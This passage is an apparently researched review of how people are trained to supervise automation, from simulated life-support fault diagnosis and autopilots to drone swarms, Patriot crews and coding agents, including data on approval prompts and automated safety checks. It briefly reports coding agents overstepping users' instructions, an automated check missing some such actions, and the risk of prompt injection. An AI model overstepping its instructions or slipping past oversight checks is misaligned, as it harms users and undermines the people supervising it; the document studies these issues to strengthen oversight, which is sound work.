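Answering questions did not improve situation awareness either, at least as measured by similar questions in the later tests. Every group scored low, so those questions may have been too hard for beginners to reveal a difference between groups. The researchers suspect that the combined training was too demanding for novices. They suggest drilling people first and adding the other methods later, which sounds sensible, though the experiment did not test it.

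"Novel" also has a limited meaning in this experiment. During the tests, students could consult a manual that gave the symptoms and remedies for 16 faults, including many they had not practised. They could therefore often solve a novel fault by matching what was on the screen to the right page, which supervisors cannot do when nobody has foreseen the fault.

Forgetting does not easily explain how the results changed over time. In every group, diagnosis was generally worst after two weeks and then improved, although the students had no practice between tests. Control of the cabin instead improved at two weeks and got worse by six. The researchers speculate that students turned to the manual more as their memory of the training faded, which would have helped them diagnose faults but left less attention for the controls. Each test also used different novel faults, some of which may have been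 harder.

### Encouraging trainees to make mistakes

Error training encourages trainees to make the mistakes that drill is meant to prevent, on the theory that a mistake shows them where they misunderstand the system.

*The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences* (Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues, 2011) compared the two methods with 38 apprentices at a German telecommunications company. Both groups had about five hours of training on CAMS. The 18 drilled apprentices followed written steps and practised each fault five times. The other 20 practised each fault three times, surrounded by posters with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Their worksheets replaced the steps with questions, such as which subsystem the fault affected and how to stabilise it before a repair, but they could still look up the steps in the manual.

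Nine weeks later, the drilled apprentices correctly diagnosed about 65% of practised faults, compared with about 27% for those given error training (percentages calculated from the paper's regression results). There was no reliable difference between the groups on novel faults, where error training was supposed to have its advantage. Together, the groups diagnosed only a third of novel faults correctly.

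Trainees who scored higher on a test of mental ability gained more from drill, although the researchers had expected structured training to matter most for less able trainees. In the regression, drill is about 56 percentage points ahead for someone one standard deviation above average ability, and about 16 points ahead for someone one standard deviation below. The smaller gap could easily be chance, and the paper describes less able trainees as doing equally well with either method. Perhaps the more able apprentices explored more freely during error training and paid less attention to the manual, but nobody recorded how they learned.

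The comparison calls for caution, partly because the groups came from different training centres, one in Frankfurt and the other in Leipzig. The groups had similar ability scores, but the centres may have differed in other ways. The apprentices had also not volunteered individually, and error training depends more than drill on people wanting to explore.

Error training has worked better in other settings. Kluge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese that found a medium benefit of 0.44 standard deviations, with larger effects when trainees got clear feedback and when the test required them to adapt what they had learned. Many of those studies taught people to use software such as word processors, where mistakes are usually visible at once. In CAMS, trainees get no signal that an action was wrong. A reading may drift out of range some time later, after several other actions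 that could also have caused it.

Overseeing a coding agent is often more like CAMS in this respect. Someone who approves a bad change to a program may see nothing wrong until the agent has made forty more changes. Letting trainees make that mistake would teach them little unless an instructor traced the failure back to the approval.

### Teaching procedures or teaching how the system works

A procedure can list steps without explaining why they work. This makes it quick to follow, but people may get stuck when it does not fit the fault.

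In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) gave 25 people about six hours of training on CAMS. Thirteen learned to follow the procedures in a fault-finding guide. If they asked how the subsystems affected one another, the instructor told them that following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage the system.

The other 12 learned how the system worked. They practised the same faults grouped by type, such as leaks, and had to predict each fault's symptoms beforehand and explain them afterwards. The instructor challenged any explanation that did not fit what the system had done.

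Seventeen of the trainees came back after eight months without practice. Those taught procedures had originally taken 92 seconds on average to identify a fault and now took 131. Those taught how the system worked had originally been slower, at 109 seconds, but now took only 113. Diagnostic accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Understanding the system seems to have helped people keep their speed, although only seven of the seventeen had been trained that way.

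The hardest faults make the obvious remedy unavailable. For example, the cooler might fail together with the temperature controls and the repair facility, so a trainee could cool the cabin only indirectly, by letting in cold nitrogen. During such faults, cabin readings were outside their limits 12.8% of the time in the first test and 6.2% eight months later. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that the second test used the same faults as the first, so they were no longer new.

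In that analysis, system training had no reliable advantage on novel faults. *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) did report an advantage. Participants completed a three-hour test, with loud noise during the middle hour. Those trained on the system controlled the cabin better, especially during unfamiliar and complex faults. But those trained on procedures did better on lower-priority tasks that required them to manage their attention, and noise impaired them less.

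The two papers may well describe the same trainees, because the earlier one also mentions a three-hour test with noise in the middle hour, though it analyses only the first hour. If so, they report a single experiment.

Older research has produced mixed results. Sauer and colleagues cite studies in which people taught procedures did at least as well as those taught principles, even on novel faults. They also cite an experiment by Patrick and Haines in which people who were taught how the components worked through a "technical story" handled novel faults better than people taught diagnostic rules.

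Hockey and colleagues recommend training people both in procedures and in how the system works, which fits their results. A supervisor with several alarms sounding may have no attention to spare for working out what the system is doing. Someone overseeing a coding agent might therefore follow a procedure for cutting off its access to a live database if it starts changing records unexpectedly. Knowing how the program and the database fit together would then help them work out what else the agent had affected.

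### Rules of thumb for unfamiliar faults

General rules take much less time to teach than the workings of a plant. In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008), Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues gave 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies about four hours of training. All learned the usual procedures, and 19 also spent 25 minutes on six rules, such as taking care not to confuse one fault with another and acting even when the situation was unfamiliar.

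A week later, the trainees who knew the rules got 37% of diagnoses wrong, compared with 53% for the others. The rules reduced errors on both practised faults (30% against 48%) and novel ones (44% against 58%).

The same trainees were worse at keeping the cabin within its limits during novel faults and the most complex faults. During the most complex faults, readings were out of range 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% for trainees without the rules. The trainees with the rules also reported being more tired and spent less time looking at the display of recent trends, which people need both to control the cabin and to diagnose faults. They behaved similarly to the people in Kerstholt's ship simulation who stopped monitoring other subsystems while they diagnosed a fault.

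Some of the benefit may have come from reminders. During the test, the rules were displayed on a card beside each screen, on three posters and in a projection of about six square metres, while the other trainees had no equivalent. The experiment therefore cannot show how well anyone would have applied the rules from memory.

An employer could also post such reminders, provided the rules do not lead people to diagnose a fault while the process deteriorates. Someone overseeing a coding agent can often pause it before investigating, but a chemical plant operator usually has to keep the process stable while looking for the fault.

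### Working out what an autopilot can still do

A supervisor can sometimes handle a fault in one part of the automation without taking over everything. Each autopilot mode depends on particular sensors. If the tube that measures airspeed becomes blocked, the mode that climbs at a chosen speed will malfunction, but the mode that climbs at a chosen rate still works. A pilot who understands this can switch modes and leave the autopilot flying.

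van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, tested three ways of teaching this with 45 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines. All of them had two hours of training in a simulator and practised five failures, flying each one twice. The groups differed in what happened on the first attempt:

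- One group learned beforehand what would fail and how to respond.
- A second group had to work it out alone.
- A third group also had to work it out but received two hints. The first came 30 to 60 seconds after the failure and narrowed down the cause, for example by asking whether the pilot could find out the current heading. The second narrowed down the solution.

Before the second attempt, every pilot learned the cause and the solution.

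The pilots then flew six test scenarios, each with one failure, and four of the failures were new. Those who had explored with hints diagnosed 74.3% of the failures correctly, compared with 51.4% for those who had explored alone and 48.6% for those who had known the answer in advance. The researchers found no difference between new and practised failures, although pilots rated the new ones as more surprising and more demanding.

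This is the best evidence among these experiments that a method can help people diagnose unrehearsed failures, and the method did not make them worse at practised ones. But the pilots who knew the answers in advance practised each failure only twice. Thorough drill might have worked better for the practised failures, as it did in CAMS.

The hints seem to have mattered a lot, since people who never get near the solution have little to learn from. Without hints, pilots who explored diagnosed no more failures than pilots who had known the answers, though they were faster to select the best mode that still worked. van Leeuwen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Carolan and colleagues in which exploration was less effective with little guidance than with more.

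A written exam alone would not have shown the benefit. On ten multiple-choice questions about the autopilot, the median score was seven for pilots who had hints, six for those who explored alone and seven for those who knew the answers in advance, and the groups did not differ reliably. Evidently, pilots can know which instruments depend on which sensor and still not use that knowledge when an instrument starts to behave oddly.

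The pilots took the test on the day of their training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The researchers had also told them to keep as much of the automation running as possible. This showed how much the pilots understood, but it may not be the best policy in a real aircraft.

### Practice without knowing what will fail

Trainers can also make exercises less predictable. In a Dutch simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a light twin-engined aircraft. Half knew which failure was coming and practised in blocks with little variation. The others met the failures in mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side affected, and did not know which failure was coming on their first attempt at each pair of exercises.

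All the pilots then faced a new combination, in which an engine lost power and the rudder later became less effective. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. But the groups did not differ reliably when the airspeed reading became faulty, a problem unrelated to anything they had practised. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots more about flying with uneven thrust without making them better at handling surprises in general. Training can evidently help people handle unrehearsed versions of a familiar problem, but the evidence is much weaker for problems of an entirely different kind.

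Instructors can also make an exercise less predictable by withholding each reading until the trainee asks for it. Trainees then have to decide which reading would distinguish one possible fault from another, instead of scanning a full panel until something looks wrong.

An instructor could use both ideas with recordings of coding agents. The trainee would get an unfinished run without being told whether anything was wrong, and would have to choose which files and test results to open. After a few minutes, the instructor might ask when the tests last passed. The next run would contain the same underlying mistake in a different program, or no mistake. Including runs without mistakes would avoid a weakness of the autopilot experiment, in which every test flight contained a failure, so a pilot who always assumed that something had broken would always have been right.

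## Drone, swarm and air-defence operators: learning when to leave the system alone

A person who supervises ten drones can attend to only one or two at a time, so the others have to operate on their own. A drone usually performs worse the longer it is left alone, but some groups of robots perform better if the supervisor leaves them alone for a while after giving a command.

### How many drones one person can supervise

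Neglect tolerance is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without human attention. During that time, the supervisor is free to deal with other vehicles. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, relates it to fan-out, the number of identical, independent vehicles that one person can control. If NT is the neglect tolerance and IT is the time the supervisor must spend on a vehicle before it can manage alone again, then:

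fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone inspects power lines for eight minutes before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes two minutes. The supervisor can attend to four other drones in the meantime, so the fan-out is 8/2 + 1, or five. A nervous supervisor who steps in after only four minutes, and still spends two minutes on each drone, can handle just three. Needless interventions therefore use up attention even when they don't harm the drone.

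Sycara calls fan-out an upper bound. In practice, two drones may need help at once, and the supervisor takes time to work out what each has been doing.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) cites an experiment in which people could manage up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance suffered. This is close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in air traffic control studies. People can manage fewer vehicles when each one needs more manual control.

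A supervisor may lose track of a fleet well before its output drops. In *FleetScape* (2026), people used a mixed-reality display to supervise 5, 10 or 15 inspection drones. The researchers froze the session at intervals to test what the supervisors knew about the drones. (The totals in the last row are calculated from the averages per drone.)

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
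| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Waypoints covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Waypoints covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

With ten drones, each drone covered almost as much as before, but the supervisors knew much less about them. A manager who looked only at output would probably not notice this until a drone needed help and nobody realised.

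Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one remote supervisor can watch five automated cars without being overwhelmed. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, mentions commercial plans for more than 30 cars per supervisor. If each intervention took two minutes, the fan-out formula implies that each of 30 cars would have to drive for 58 minutes without help.

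Supervisors seem to benefit from alarms that show which robots need help, even if they choose the order of repairs themselves. Sycara describes an experiment in which people searched for victims with a team of robots that sometimes failed. People repaired the robots faster with an alarm panel showing every failed robot than with a queue that directed them to one robot at a time. In a second experiment, where some repairs took longer than others, a queue that put the quickest repairs first did about as well overall as the panel.

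### Why a later command can finish the job sooner

Neglect tolerance assumes that performance declines without attention. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, studied systems that can instead do better if the human waits before giving the next input, a property called neglect benevolence. A robot swarm can have this property because its members follow simple rules based on their neighbours, and the group needs time to settle after each command.

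Suppose a swarm of drones is spreading out from a tight cluster to form a circle with a radius of 100 metres. Each drone's speed is proportional to the distance it has left, with 10 metres per second at 100 metres to go and 1 metre per second at 10 metres to go. Just as the drones set off, the supervisor learns that the radius should be only 40 metres.

If the supervisor sends the new command at once, the drones start at 4 metres per second and slow down as they approach their places. With *d* metres to go, a drone needs 10 × ln(*d*) seconds to get within a metre of its place, which is about 37 seconds for 40 metres. But if the supervisor waits five seconds, the drones keep heading for the larger circle at higher speed and are already 39 metres out when the new command is sent, so it only has to hold them there.

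| Supervisor sends the command after | Radius at that moment | Total time to form the new circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | 37 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 26 metres | 29 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 39 metres | 5 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 55 metres | 35 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 63 metres | 41 seconds |

Waiting helps as long as each second of delay takes more than a second off the time the swarm will need after the command. Waiting three seconds cuts that time from 37 seconds to 26. Once the drones have passed the 40-metre circle, further delay takes them farther from it. If the new circle had been larger than the old one, the supervisor should have sent the command immediately.

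The example is deliberately simple. The drones can stop instantly, and a designer could remove most of the benefit of waiting by letting them fly faster over short distances.

The formal definition starts with the rules by which a system changes, a measure of performance such as time to reach the goal, a human input and a set of goal states. According to Sycara, a state is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state leads to worse performance than applying it later could have. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that this holds for a class of linear systems, which Sycara describes as all stable linear time-invariant systems, meaning those that follow fixed linear rules and settle down by themselves. The proof shows that such states exist, not that waiting always helps.

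Operators can meet some deadlines only by delaying a command. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, the best time to send a command to robots in a room was 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was sent later.

Nagavalli and colleagues also devised an algorithm for finding the best moment to give a command. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that the calculation is complex because it involves working out how long the swarm would take to settle after commands at different times. The survey suggests that designers might instead estimate the best moment from the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the intended direction and how well they are holding together. Supervisors could learn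 to use the same cues.

Something similar may happen with a coding agent that is halfway through renaming a function in 30 files. A new instruction at that point could leave the program broken, while a minute later the agent would start from a working program. This is a good reason to delay a change of plan, but a poor one to delay stopping an agent that is deleting data.

### How people time their commands to a swarm

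Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 targets. The participants had ten minutes of training. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay fairly close together.

Each time people sent a new heading, every robot misinterpreted it, often by a wide angle, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbours' every two seconds. People could also order the robots to keep a certain distance from one another, but giving that order too soon interfered with the averaging.

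Everyone worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, signals took 10 seconds to travel each way, so people saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. The third had the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
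| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Because of the delay, people waited to see a command's effect before sending another. Their swarms had more time to settle and stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

The experiment supports the idea that waiting helps a swarm hold together, but not that it helps people find more targets. Participants found fewer targets with the delay, and with the predictive display they did about as well as with no delay. The delay also forced them to wait, which is different from recognising when waiting is useful. A better test would leave the signals undelayed and teach half the participants to hold back.

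In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people decide when to divert a swarm to a new formation while it was still moving towards another. They found that people could learn to approximate the optimal timing.

Displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement more clearly could improve operators' performance. Sycara explains that people recognise a flock because its members move together, but a swarm changing formation gives them few such signs. The researchers therefore looked for ways to show operators when the swarm was closest to the path it would take to the new formation.

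A task like this is useful for training because the instructor can tell trainees how many seconds early or late they were. Supervisors seldom get such feedback at work. But a trainee may learn only the timing of one swarm, so a course should include swarms that settle at different speeds and some cases in which it is best to intervene immediately.

The harm from a bad command also depends on how strongly the swarm responds to it. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, by Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, simulated a supervisor who directs robots to a promising site without knowing that traps surround it. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots when the command influenced them strongly, but no more than 21% when a weaker command left more of the decisions to the swarm. Ashcraft and colleagues list training as one way to prevent bad commands, but they studied how designers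 can limit the damage from them.

### Experienced supervisors gave a robot more time

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone watched the same recordings until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination, and the researchers then simulated the result.

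Novices intervened earlier, often because the robot had stopped or was close to an obstacle, while people with more experience gave it more time to free itself. One person with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time."

There was no statistically significant increase in how much the robot explored after novices intervened, compared with what it would have done alone. It did explore more after the other two groups intervened. This does not prove that the novices' timing was to blame, because they also tended to send the robot in unhelpful directions and might have done just as badly if they had waited.

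In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected that mistake.

Only five participants were experienced, and the study compared levels of expertise without training anyone. The analysis also seems to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, so the differences are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

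Experienced air traffic controllers in Brisbane intervened more often than trainees, which seems to be the opposite of the result for robot supervisors. This may be because the controllers had learned from experience that aircraft stray from their predicted positions, while the robot supervisors had learned that a stuck robot often gets going again. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, so an instructor could not have identified the novices by asking how confident they were.

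### An alert that made people less likely to step in

Supervisors of automated cars face a similar question whenever a car stops, since it may be stuck or just waiting at a traffic light. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people watch simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each. Participants passed any car that seemed to need help to another operator.

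A timer showed how long each car had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason for the stop. After ten seconds, the border of the video usually turned amber. In each session, the researchers withheld this alert for one car's last stop. They expected that, without the alert, people would miss more cars that needed help.

Instead, people intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help (p = .004) and when it did not (p = .002). The alert therefore reduced both needless and needed interventions. In signal detection terms, it seems mainly to have raised the response threshold. The results do not show that people became better at telling stuck cars from waiting ones.

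Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop creates tension and that people prefer acting to waiting. The alert may have reassured people that the car had detected its situation. But the instructions said that a green border meant the car was not stationary, so a stopped car that stayed green appeared to have a fault, and calling for help would have been sensible. The missing alert also always came at a car's last stop of the session, by which time people's behaviour may have changed for other reasons.

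The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (r = .828). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Several participants wanted to see what the passengers were doing. A long stop is some evidence of trouble, but supervisors also need to know how long that kind of stop normally takes.

Participants had the timer throughout, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether it reduced interventions. They found it useful, though it may also have encouraged them to act as time passed. The car's messages had the clearest influence. People intervened 92% of the time when a car signalled that it needed help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Following the messages works well if the car detects when it is stuck, but offers little protection when the messages are wrong.

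### What Patriot crews need to learn

Leaving a weapon system alone can be fatal. Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system, can engage targets automatically while its crew monitors it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles this way in both Gulf wars. But it also reports an unacceptable number of friendly-fire engagements, particularly in the Iraq war that began in 2003, because of errors in classifying radar detections. However, a crew that overrides a correct engagement may let a missile through.

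Hawley and colleagues argue that supervising such a system is a different job from operating it by hand and needs different training. They suggest teaching people first to monitor and intervene, then to learn from experience and instruct the computer, and finally to plan. The courses would be spread over a career, with periods of work between them. They based the order on a model of how a supervisor's tasks fit together and did not compare it with any other order.

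They also warn that even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports that Patriot crews on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Training rarely includes long, uneventful watches, so crews get little practice at staying alert before they deploy.

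Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Difficulty combining critical information came second, at 5.6, while automation bias scored only 3.0.

Most of the soldiers thought their training had made them unlikely to accept a firing recommendation without question. But in one of the Berlin experiments, most students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Highly experienced soldiers were more worried and said crews could still rely too much on the system in other ways.

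The researchers identified six key skills: teamwork within the crew, decision-making, interpretation of data, situation awareness, operation of the system and vigilance. They made seven recommendations for training:

- Measure supervisory skills in a standard way, as well as outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed a missile.
- Teach why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, instead of adding more procedures.
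- Help crews understand early on how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
- Use team scenarios away from the equipment to practise thinking through the later consequences of an action.
- Teach crews how to divide and coordinate their work, so they do not have to discover this by trial and error.
- Show which data and messages contribute to situation awareness and where they come from.
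- Train people in one another's roles before deployment.

The study did not test these seven proposals, which come from people who know the job. The second fits the finding that trainees who understood a simulated life-support system lost less of their speed at identifying faults over eight months. But none of the seven directly teaches a crew when to override the system and when to let it fire. To teach that, exercises would need to include correct and incorrect classifications that look alike at first, and instructors would have to count both the friendly aircraft saved and the real threats missed.

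### Training for drone supervisors

Drone supervisors may need regular refresher training. *I think, therefore I hit*, a study of brain activity and performance in complex tasks, notes that people usually retain motor skills for years but lose cognitive skills much sooner. Automation takes over the motor tasks first, so drone supervisors rely mainly on cognitive skills. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*, a review of work on remotely operated machines, proposes adding neurotechnology to advanced training and simulation.

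A simpler experiment would teach supervisors how long their drones usually take to recover from common difficulties. One group could learn these times from recordings, including some in which the drone never recovers, while another practised for just as long without the recordings. Both groups would then supervise a fleet in which some drones recover on their own and others need help. If the trained group left more of the recovering drones alone and reached the stuck ones no later, the training would have taught them more than to wait longer.

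## What is known about people overseeing AI agents

Most evidence about people supervising AI agents comes from programming, where people took up agents early and the tools keep detailed logs. The logs record what supervisors did in very large numbers of sessions, but rarely whether they were right to do it. Experiments are a better way to find that out, though most so far have been small.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

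In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

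Anthropic explains this as a difference in how experienced users supervise. A newcomer who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so has little need to interrupt. Someone who has switched the prompts off has to watch the agent and step in. This is plausible, but the study cannot show whether the interruptions were necessary or well timed. To find out, researchers would have to let copies of the interrupted runs continue and look for runs that somebody should have stopped but didn't.

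The rise may also have other causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

People often interrupted agents for reasons other than a failure. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 19%, people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

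Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less help, but the count would also have fallen if they had stopped paying attention.

Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These pauses are useful, but a supervisor who gets used to them may start to assume that all is well whenever the agent doesn't ask a question.

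### What people do at a permission prompt

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect supervisor will approve 97% of them. But users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. (A plan may be easier to judge than a command, and changing it takes little effort.)

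To test whether people would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of the automated check used in auto mode. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped. Some cells are calculated from the published totals.

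| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level.

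People also added little protection beyond the check. They blocked only 5% of the commands it missed, about a third of their rate on the commands it caught. Blocking every command that either the person or the check flagged would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify changing the default in its own product, so they deserve some scrutiny. The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have cared less than they would at work. The announcement also does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

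Anthropic's March account gave less favourable results for the check. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

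Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

An independent survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance. This resembles the Berlin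 finding that people who had learned to check one function of a diagnostic aid kept trusting the others.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect a course that only describes past incidents to help much.

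### Whether people should do this job at all

Leaving the approval of an agent's actions to software also has risks. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent will read.

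The case is convincing for routine commands because nobody can give full attention to hundreds of prompts a day when almost all are harmless. The experiment shows how badly people do when they try. It did not test whether training would help, but training would have to improve performance enormously to close the gap.

The case is much weaker for supervision as a whole, because an automated check looks for dangerous actions and most interventions have another purpose. An agent could pass a safety check at every step while building the wrong feature. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

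Software can also make a reviewer's job more manageable by screening out routine actions. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a check blocks 83% of these and 0.4% of the harmless ones, as in Anthropic's March figures. If every blocked action went to the reviewer, they would see about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about one in six would involve a dangerous action. They would have more reason to read each prompt, but they would not see the dangerous actions the check missed.

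When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue instead of asking a person. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The supervisor may then face the out-of-the-loop problem in the middle of a troubled run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What people miss when they check an agent's work

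Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the other two it had a fault that the tests did not catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

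Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a usable result. Most of the failures did not come from a lack of checking:

- In 65 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests.
- In 40, they checked something specific to the task's requirements.
- In 35, their checks produced evidence of the fault.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the fault. (Two more faults were fixed by other routes.)

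For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Participants therefore had to think of what might be wrong before they could choose a useful test.

In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, people rated their confidence at four or five out of five. When they missed a fault, they spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task, compared with 10.8 minutes when they fixed it. They also spent less of that time without typing. Whether a supervisor looks busy or idle may not show whether they are thinking. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers, similarly notes that an open window or moving cursor in a screen recording does not prove that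 anyone is paying attention.

Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They did extra checks about equally often in both halves but recognised more of the faults in the second, which is encouraging for training. However, every participant saw the results, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

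A visible failure seems to have made people more alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the fault came in the very next task, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In Berlin, by contrast, a single early failure still affected students' checking after 20 correct diagnoses. The Berlin students knew exactly which readings to open, while the participants here had to invent a test each time, which may be a harder habit to keep up.

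Agents that operate a web browser present similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company asked such an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price for a child after failing to find it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

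In a second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished work was correct, using different summaries of the trace. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can easily contain an error, such as a wrong price.

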